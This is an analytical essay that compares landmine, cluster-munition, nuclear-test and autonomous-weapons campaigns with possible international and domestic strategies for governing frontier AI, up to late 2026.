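Members of the mine ban have mostly kept their promises, but Greece and Ukraine missed their stockpile destruction deadlines by more than a decade. In 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border, which Cambodia denies. Compliance with the cluster munition treaty has been better, with no confirmed use by any member since states adopted it in 2008.

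*Landmine Monitor* recorded about 9,000 casualties in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013, but the number rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Myanmar. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 total. Home-made mines, made mostly by armed groups that cannot sign treaties, caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type. Factory-made anti-personnel mines killed or injured 1,540 people that year, three times as many as in 2020.

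Recorded cluster munition casualties rose from 277 in 2018 to 360 in 2020, according to Scoop's *Civilian Casualties Rise, Despite Progress In Eliminating Cluster Bombs* (2021). Ukraine alone had at least 927 in 2025. These totals depend heavily on where wars break out and how well casualties are recorded, so they can't establish whether the treaties saved lives, but they do show how much harm a few armies outside a ban can still cause.

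### American landmine policy

The United States has long been Bower's best example, because it changed its conduct without joining the treaty. Abramson writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that the country made no new anti-personnel mines, sent none abroad until 2024, and used them only once after refusing to sign. According to TRT World, that use was in Afghanistan in 2002, when special forces laid mines while waiting for helicopters.

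The United States changed its policy on anti-personnel mines much more often than its conduct. President Clinton promised in 1998 to join the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found alternatives, and President George W. Bush dropped the promise in 2004. In 2014 President Obama gave up the mines everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. According to the Stimson Center, the first Trump administration allowed mines that destroy or deactivate themselves to be used anywhere if a combatant commander judged them necessary. President Biden returned to Obama's approach in 2022, but in November and December 2024 he announced shipments of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, ending a 32-year halt to exports.

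On 2 December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled Biden's policy. In his memo, he called mines a "force multiplier" and ordered a new policy within 90 days (Department of War, 2025). Under interim rules, regional commanders can approve the use of mines in major or exceptional operations, without geographic limits. The rules still forbid "persistent" mines. Every activated mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up device that deactivates it.

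Those limits are real, but they owe little to the Ottawa treaty. Hegseth cites the 1996 CCW protocol on mines, which the United States has joined, and never mentions the treaty's total ban. Campaigners rejected the protocol as too weak, but it has lasted longer in American policy than the influence of the ban they won.

In March 2026, photographs from near Shiraz, Iran, appeared to show American anti-tank mines, the first sign in over two decades of US forces using mines of any kind, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines but allows anti-tank mines. The Gator system that scatters these anti-tank mines also carries anti-personnel mines, so Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking what American aircraft had dropped. TRT World reported that the photographs showed no anti-personnel mines.

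Sceptics can explain most of this history without the treaty. From 1991 the United States fought mainly weaker opponents, usually on the offensive and with control of the air, and mines would often have hindered its own troops. It sent mines abroad when Ukraine was defending a long front against Russia. Still, although the stigma against mines did not stop the 2024 shipments, it made the administration explain them. Biden called them a limited exception to a policy that remained in force, which is how Bower would expect a government influenced by a ban to defend itself.

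### Cluster munitions in Ukraine

Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine since the start of the full-scale invasion, and Ukraine has used them too. Neither country has joined the ban. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*.

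Biden called the first transfer of cluster shells a very difficult decision, and Ukraine promised in writing to keep them out of cities and to record where it fired them. Britain, Canada and Spain publicly distanced themselves from the decision, but no ally reduced its cooperation with the United States over the transfers, and American shells reportedly travelled to Ukraine through Germany, a treaty member. The treaty also limited its members' own aid to Ukraine, since they could not send shells they had destroyed.

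A planned shipment could be a more direct test of the duty not to assist. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a plan to move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies would handle them, and Bulgaria belongs to the treaty.

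The market has started to recover as well. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions left the business in 2016, and Israel announced in 2020 that its last known producer had stopped. The shrinking market had made the weapons harder to buy, but in September 2025 a single large customer, the Pentagon, restarted production by signing a three-year contract for Israel to make them and deliver them to the United States.

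In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the ban. Only Russia joined it, and the 138 states in favour included 25 outside the treaty. Those 25 votes offer some support for Bower's view that outsiders come to accept the standard, though voting for a resolution requires very little of a government.

### The withdrawals

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munition treaty. Between June and August that year, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. The three Baltic exits took effect in December, and Finland's and Poland's in early 2026. All five governments cited the danger from Russia. Of the six European NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway remains in the landmine treaty.

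Some of these governments want mines quickly. According to Common Dreams, Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, told Reuters that his country was interested in "large quantities as soon as possible". Finland joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. It now plans to acquire a million, according to Overton's *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026).

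Ukraine could not withdraw as its neighbours did, because a state at war when its six-month notice ends remains bound until the fighting is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied at their December meeting that the treaty does not permit suspension.

The coalitions tried to make the withdrawals embarrassing and to keep them from spreading. Human Rights Watch (2025) asked governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning them, and the campaign declared in its press release for Landmine Monitor that "turning back is not an option". Member states were much milder, expressing "regret" in their final report and calling the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Some delegations said they understood the departing states' security concerns, which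 probably limited the stigma. Campaigners could describe what mines do to civilians, but they could not offer another means of defence to a country that expected an invasion.

This is good evidence for the sceptics, though not conclusive. Governments that had accepted the ban in safer times dropped it when they thought mines might help them survive. But the five waited more than three years after the invasion, left openly instead of cheating, and now have to rebuild stocks and production lines. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, although its border is much shorter than Finland's. No other member has followed the five, and a few countries have joined, so the treaty has not collapsed.

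### The nuclear ban

Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because the governments that own them consider them essential. On the day states adopted the treaty banning them in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. No nuclear-armed state is known to have given up a warhead because of the treaty. China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 by January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

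The ban has had more influence on investors. The Dutch peace group PAX and ICAN counted 338 financial institutions with substantial investments in or loans to nuclear weapons makers in 2021, and 260 in early 2025. Some funds cited the treaty when they changed their rules. But the manufacturers depend much more on government contracts than on any one shareholder, and divestment has not changed what they build. Since 2022, some European funds have also loosened their rules on arms companies.

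### What other countries could do about frontier AI

Most frontier AI comes from companies in the United States and China, and President Trump has rejected any global scheme to control it. Other governments have some power over these companies, whatever the two countries agree. Unlike stigma, this power works through customers, courts and supplies, and it can affect a company even if the company's own government approves of what it does.

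Market access is the most direct tool. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and lets the European Commission restrict a dangerous general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the market. This sort of pressure can work. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

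OpenAI could meet Italy's demands cheaply. Suppose a developer earns 30 per cent of its profits in countries that have joined an AI treaty. If the treaty requires an outside safety test that would cost 2 per cent of the developer's worldwide profits, it will take the test. If the treaty would stop it from building a stronger model, and it expects to lose half its customers worldwide to a rival that builds one, it will do better to leave those countries. Meta, for example, withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

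**Liability** would let injured people sue a developer that sells in their country. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. A victim will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. This should encourage developers to prevent ordinary accidents. It deters less as the possible damage grows, since a company can lose no more than it owns, and nobody could collect compensation after the worst disasters that campaigners fear. Victims who win in their own courts may also struggle to collect from a foreign developer. In 2010 the US Congress barred American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fell short of American free speech protections, and it could protect AI companies in a similar way.

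The chip supply chain gives a few countries much more power over AI than they had over landmines, which almost any workshop can make. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. German firms supply its mirrors and lasers, Japanese firms supply chemicals and other equipment, a Taiwanese company makes most leading AI chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory those chips need. The Dutch government has already used this power, though at American urging, by keeping ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019.

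Using it against American developers would be very different. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source from San Diego, so Washington could stop ASML's production too. The machines' buyers are mostly chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and a restriction would hit them before it reached an AI company. It would also work slowly, because existing machines would keep making chips as long as someone could maintain them. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, European carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months.

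Data centres are easier for a host government to regulate. It could require a licence for large training runs, send inspectors, and cut the power if a company refused to cooperate. Norway and the United Arab Emirates could do this with the OpenAI projects planned on their territory. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States held about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. A company facing strict rules abroad could train its models at home and use foreign data centres only to serve foreign customers.

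**Independent testing** needs the least cooperation from the leading powers once a model is public. A group of governments could fund a shared laboratory to test every important model and publish the results in a form that regulators, insurers and customers could use. The laboratory could examine models with published weights, including many Chinese ones, without permission. Testing a model before release, when the results often matter most, would require the developer's permission.

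### Would this bind the developers?

An AI treaty might influence the leading developers even if their governments stayed out. A handful of companies build the strongest models, whereas a landmine treaty has to influence dozens of armies and rebel groups. These companies need huge revenues to pay for their next models, and losing Europe, Canada, Australia and several rich Asian countries at once would hurt their income and worry their investors. Training also costs so much that a company would rather make one model for the whole world than a separate one for each market. If treaty members required safeguards during training, customers in countries outside the treaty, such as the United States, would get them too, even if their governments had agreed to nothing. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for companies adopting European rules everywhere because running two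 versions costs more.

Opponents can answer that this pressure affects only sales, and the gravest dangers may arise before there is anything to sell. A company could train a model, use it internally to speed up research, and offer Europeans an older one. A ban on releasing the newest model would not prevent recursive self-improvement inside a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. Many safeguards are also added after training, as filters or usage rules that a company can switch on for one country and off for another, so the Brussels effect would not spread them to the United States. A developer under pressure could rely on its home market and on government contracts, and Chinese developers already earn little in Europe.

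The American government could also defend its companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology firms. Such threats would discourage governments that already depend on the United States. The coalition would need nearly all of the large markets to stay in, because companies could move their business to any that left.

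As with consumer boycotts, the leverage looks stronger for demands that companies can easily meet, such as testing and incident reporting, than for limits on how capable a model may become. Middle powers acting together could probably win many of the measures in the September appeal. A prohibition on superintelligence would require companies to give up what they expect to be the most valuable product in history, and the markets outside the United States and China don't look large enough to outweigh that loss.

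### When partial compliance is enough

Most of the harm from landmines grows with the number laid. If ten armies each lay a thousand mines a year and nine of them stop, farmers face a thousand new mines a year instead of ten thousand. So campaigners could reasonably accept a treaty without the United States, and the mine ban can succeed even though Russia and Myanmar still lay mines.

When any single developer could cause a catastrophe, the value of partial compliance depends on how likely each developer is to cause one. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If nine stop, the risk falls to 5 per cent, so partial compliance would still help a great deal. But if the technology is so hard to control that each developer has a 50 per cent chance of disaster, a disaster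 is almost certain with ten developers and still 50 per cent likely with one. That risk is too high to call the treaty a success, even with 90 per cent compliance.

Developers are also unlikely to pose equal risks. If the most advanced company accounts for most of the danger, a treaty that stops nine weaker ones does little to reduce it. A treaty that binds only willing countries may stop the more cautious developers and leave the least cautious in the lead. It could also help, because a developer with fewer rivals may feel able to slow down and test more carefully. It is hard to know in advance which effect would be larger.

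The economist Scott Barrett classifies global problems by whose effort decides the outcome. Smallpox could return from any country where it survived, so eradication required success everywhere, including Somalia, where the last natural outbreak occurred in 1977. Preventing the first uncontrollable AI system would also require success everywhere, but AI developers have the added motive of staying ahead of their competitors.

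Campaigners would therefore need to match an AI treaty's membership to the danger it addresses. Canada, Europe and their partners could reduce fraud, unsafe products and some kinds of misuse without the United States or China, because each model they fix or keep off the market spares some victims. A treaty meant to stop anyone from building a system that humans cannot control has to cover every country where a company could build one, starting with the United States and China, which are furthest ahead.

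## Campaigning inside the countries that hold the technology

Cold War campaigners against nuclear weapons also needed the leading powers to act. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could end their arms race, so American activists mainly tried to persuade American voters, senators and presidents. Their two largest efforts were the campaign against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s and the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s.

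### Fallout, baby teeth and the treaty of 1963

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The crew fell ill and one man died. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was showing up in American wheat and milk. The body treats strontium much like calcium and stores it in growing bones and teeth. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised doubts.

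To measure the contamination, a citizens' group in St. Louis that included university scientists began asking parents in late 1958 to send in their children's baby teeth. It gave the children buttons reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science", and had collected more than 300,000 teeth by 1970. The average St. Louis child born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950, according to *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011). Eric Reiss, a physician from Washington University, presented survey results to the Senate in support of the 1963 treaty.

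Some accounts overstate the tooth survey's influence. Children born in 1963 kept their baby teeth until about 1969, so the fifty-fold figure cannot have swayed any senator. President Eisenhower announced a halt to tests in August 1958, before the tooth collection began, although Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably contributed to his decision. But the survey gave parents a personal reason to care about fallout and gave senators evidence from outside the government.

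The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, turned this worry into political pressure. It introduced itself in 1957 with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. A later advertisement showed the childcare author Benjamin Spock looking at a little girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried". By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the testing moratorium that the three powers had begun the year before, according to *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984). The Soviet Union resumed testing anyway in 1961, and the United States soon followed.

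SANE's co-chair, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, also worked in private. *Looking Back*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes how Cousins carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on trips in December 1962 and April 1963. Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech on peace and supplied a draft. Kennedy's speech in June 1963 opened the way to final talks in Moscow, and the Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19 that September.

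Kennedy had other reasons to want the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He worried most about China. The documents that Burr and Montford collected also show why the ban was only partial. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They had asked for eight to ten inspections a year, and Kennedy might have settled for five or six, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. The negotiators gave up on a full ban and prohibited tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space. America's military chiefs dropped their opposition once the White House agreed to conditions that included further testing.

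The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Boyer notes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. Public interest also collapsed. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war as the country's most urgent problem, but in 1965 only 16 per cent did. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Calmer relations with Moscow partly explain the decline. But the campaign had also won its audience by talking about the danger to children from fallout in milk, and far fewer people worried about underground tests in Nevada once the milk was safer.

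### The Nuclear Freeze

In the late 1970s, peace groups were asking the United States to unilaterally stop building nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them in December 1979 that most Americans would support a halt if it applied to both superpowers. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Making the freeze mutual answered the most obvious objection, that America would be disarming alone.

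In November 1980, activists in western Massachusetts put a nuclear freeze on the ballot earlier than the movement's leaders wanted, and won in 59 of 62 towns, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 local communities that Ronald Reagan carried in the presidential election that day. The leaders then put their headquarters in St. Louis instead of an east coast city, to look less like the usual protesters. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people marched in New York, and that autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

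Congress was harder to win over. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, with an amendment that would cancel the freeze unless arms cuts followed. Later that month it voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze. Maar argues that politicians used the movement's popularity to win elections and then weakened what they had promised. Reagan had announced a missile defence programme in March 1983, which offered frightened voters a different hope. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states. Polls in 1983 had found 72 per cent support for a freeze, but evidently few supporters based their vote on it.

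### Did the campaign move Reagan?

Reagan began his presidency with a huge arms build-up but later signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. Wittner, who has written a memoir of his own activism, gives the campaign much of the credit. Reagan first declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution. In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later told Wittner that the White House saw the Freeze as a threat to funding for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election.

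Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, is more sceptical. Reagan had favoured abolishing atomic weapons as early as 1945, so the movement did not need to persuade him. The White House treated the Freeze as a domestic political problem and tried to split off its Christian supporters using the issues of abortion and school prayer, while continuing the arms build-up. The movement had also lost most of its strength before Reagan's second term, when the serious bargaining took place. By then Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted deep cuts, led the Soviet Union.

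The White House memos that Maar found can support either side. One aide argued in 1982 that the administration could not co-opt any significant part of the movement without adopting the "freeze language". This suggests that public pressure changed what Reagan said, but also that some of the change was public relations. Conservatives worried that the change went further. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes one who complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration, though Wittner thinks this was exaggerated.

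In his Stanford thesis, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf distinguished the ways such pressure might work. Activists can make a president worry about the next election. They can break up the agreement among experts and members of Congress that a policy depends on. They can also supply ideas that some officials find useful, or give a foreign government an opening to appeal to the American public. Knopf found that activism had some effect on policy in every case he studied, though the way it worked varied.

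There is strong evidence that the Freeze influenced Reagan's language, but weaker evidence that it influenced his first arms proposal, a November 1981 offer to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. The Freeze barely had a national following then, and Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* describes pressure for talks from West European leaders, who faced large protests at home. The treaties probably owed more to Gorbachev than to any American campaign. The Freeze did leave allies in Congress, including Senator Mark Hatfield, who co-sponsored the Freeze resolution in 1982 and co-wrote the 1992 law that halted American nuclear tests.

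### Scientists across the divide

The Pugwash conferences have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground tests with fewer foreign inspectors. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three of them. The proposal gave negotiators an option that neither government had to present as its own concession, though the two sides still failed to agree on a complete test ban.

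In 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify a ban. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The agreement let American seismologists put three monitoring stations within 125 miles of the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, and let Soviet scientists do the same near the Nevada site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*. The Americans were installing equipment by July. In September 1987, the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to see how well the stations could detect them.

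Marchers could show public support for a test ban, but not that a ban would work. The seismologists' measurements improved estimates of the size of Soviet tests, and their project showed that Moscow would let American instruments and their operators near its most secret sites. Yevgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice-president, was also an adviser to Gorbachev. He presented the project as a demonstration that verification was possible, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

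Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a study of these contacts, explains why that mattered. Outsiders had great difficulty reaching the top of the Soviet system, but a scientist who did could change policy quickly because the leader did not need to win over a legislature. In the United States, outsiders could easily get a hearing but struggled to get a decision. The seismologists' success fits this pattern, and so does its limit. Gorbachev resumed testing in February 1987 because the Americans had never stopped. The project also brought him good publicity, and one scientist told the Los Angeles Times of a "strong suspicion" that the Soviets had motives other than science.

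### What American voters think about AI

American polls on AI are about as favourable to campaigners as any the Freeze had. In October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent said too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026). A Quinnipiac poll a month earlier found 73 per cent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026).

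These polls do not show how many people would change their vote. Agreeing with a pollster's question takes less conviction than naming a problem unprompted. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war without being prompted. When Gallup asked people in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly any mentioned AI. More would probably mention it after the incidents of 2026, but many are likely to name the economy or the cost of living instead.

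The closest parallel to the Freeze's local ballots has been the votes on data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. These votes show that AI can get people to vote, and a company with fewer data centres can train fewer large models. But the companies can answer these complaints much as governments answered complaints about fallout. In September they agreed to give more money to local schools or help reduce energy costs, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If that satisfies the neighbours, the most dangerous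 research can continue.

### Congress, the states and campaign money

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what campaigners against recursive self-improvement want. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

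None of these is law, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. President Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, and approving a treaty would take two-thirds of the Senate. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the United States had helped negotiate.

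State legislatures have moved faster. In 2025 California, home to most of the leading developers, required them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law. When the industry's allies tried to suspend state AI laws that July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. The state laws require less than the federal proposals would, but they bind frontier companies without a treaty. A new federal law could still override them.

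Some campaigners lobby legislators one at a time. ControlAI began in Britain, where its staff briefed more than 70 members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures in about six months. By December 2025, more than 100 legislators had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The group has since taken the same approach in Washington. This approach is slow, but it suits an issue on which many politicians have not yet taken a position. Despite the legislators' support, the British government has still not passed an AI bill.

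The industry can spend far more than safety campaigners. Leading the Future, a political fund whose founders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's safety law. Meta started its own political funds. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who want stronger rules. That money helps safety campaigners compete, but it leaves them partly reliant on a frontier developer.

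Anthropic also writes legislation. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company promised to reword the section on state laws after safety advocates objected.

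### The self-policing accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things, or had promised to.

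Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Each company has some reason to report a rival's lapse, but all six share an interest in avoiding stricter rules. Five days earlier, Aguirre had argued that almost daily incidents showed AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

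With the accord, Trump offered worried voters reassurance without limiting AI development, much as Reagan did in response to the Freeze. Earlier the same day, he had promised never to stifle AI's growth. But the signatories conceded that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Campaigners can now ask each company who its auditor is and what the auditor found. They can also ask Congress to require what the companies say they already accept. But if the accord satisfies voters, it could shrink the campaigners' audience, as the 1963 treaty shrank SANE's.

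### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), announced a regular dialogue. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as the 1963 US-Soviet hotline was meant to, but it does not limit what any company builds. A few days later, Trump told reporters that he had not wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading".

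Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower commitment in writing, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

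No public evidence connects these talks to campaigners. Scientists are more likely to have helped prepare for them. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have met since 2019 to discuss AI and national security. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, more closely resemble the Pugwash conferences. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Western campaigners made similar demands to governments eighteen months later.

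These scientists have yet to produce anything like the seismic stations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that researchers should take a leading part in building the tools that military AI agreements would need. It says it may be too early for arms control itself, and suggests that governments start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk by sharing information. American and Chinese researchers could jointly test a model, or a method for monitoring a data centre, before either government promised anything. They would need access that only companies or governments can give, and some of the work might break current export or secrecy rules.

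### What can replace public pressure in China

Public anger can change Chinese technology policy when it concerns everyday harm. A 2020 magazine investigation into how delivery apps pushed riders to speed and run red lights caused an outcry online, and rules on algorithms that took effect in 2022 included protections for delivery workers. But nobody can organise a Freeze-style campaign in China, because there are no ballot measures or competitive national elections, the police would stop a large unauthorised march, and foreign NGOs need an official sponsor to operate. The public may not want a slowdown either. People in Asia tend to be more excited about AI than people in North America and Europe, according to Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026).

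Evangelista's account of Soviet policy suggests working through people the leadership already trusts. Yao, who teaches at Tsinghua, received a public letter of praise from Xi in 2024. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The party also has reasons to fear a technology that nobody can control. Chinese scientists can explain to officials how people might lose control of AI, though they can't openly campaign against government policy. A leader who accepts their advice can also quickly drop it.

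American campaigners have little influence in Beijing, but they may be able to change what Washington offers. Forsberg's proposed nuclear freeze appealed to voters because it would have bound both superpowers. Campaigners could similarly propose an American limit on self-improving AI that takes effect only if China adopts a matching one. Such a limit would address the fear of falling behind and give Xi's scientific advisers a specific proposal to argue for.

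## Autonomous weapons: the landmine strategy applied to AI

Campaigners have been trying for 14 years to win a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October 2012, several NGOs met in New York and formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. They wanted a ban on these weapons before armies came to depend on them. The founders included Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada, Article 36 and the Nobel Women's Initiative, whose chair, Jody Williams, had organised the landmine campaign. Mary Wareham, who had helped Williams coordinate that campaign, coordinated the new one.

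The coalition against autonomous weapons followed the landmine model closely. It demanded a total ban, argued that machines could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers, and took the demand to the CCW, knowing it might have to leave that forum. Scientists played a larger part than they had in the landmine campaign. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics that had been warning about the weapons since 2009, helped to found the coalition. The Future of Life Institute stayed outside the coalition but supported its aims. It published an open letter from AI researchers in 2015 and later a widely watched video, *Slaughterbots*, about swarms of small drones that hunt people.

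The campaign got governments' attention quickly. In November 2013, seven months after the coalition's public launch in London, the CCW's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) reports that governments almost unanimously credit civil society with putting the subject on the UN's arms control agenda.

### Thirteen years in the CCW

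Diplomats held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group first met in 2017 and has met nearly every year since. For years it could only discuss the subject and report back. At the end of 2021, a review conference told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later, states asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning draft clauses that might or might not become law.

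From 2024, the group's Dutch chair wrote those clauses into a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises after each round of comments. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that the number of countries passed 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, when a group of African states joined them.

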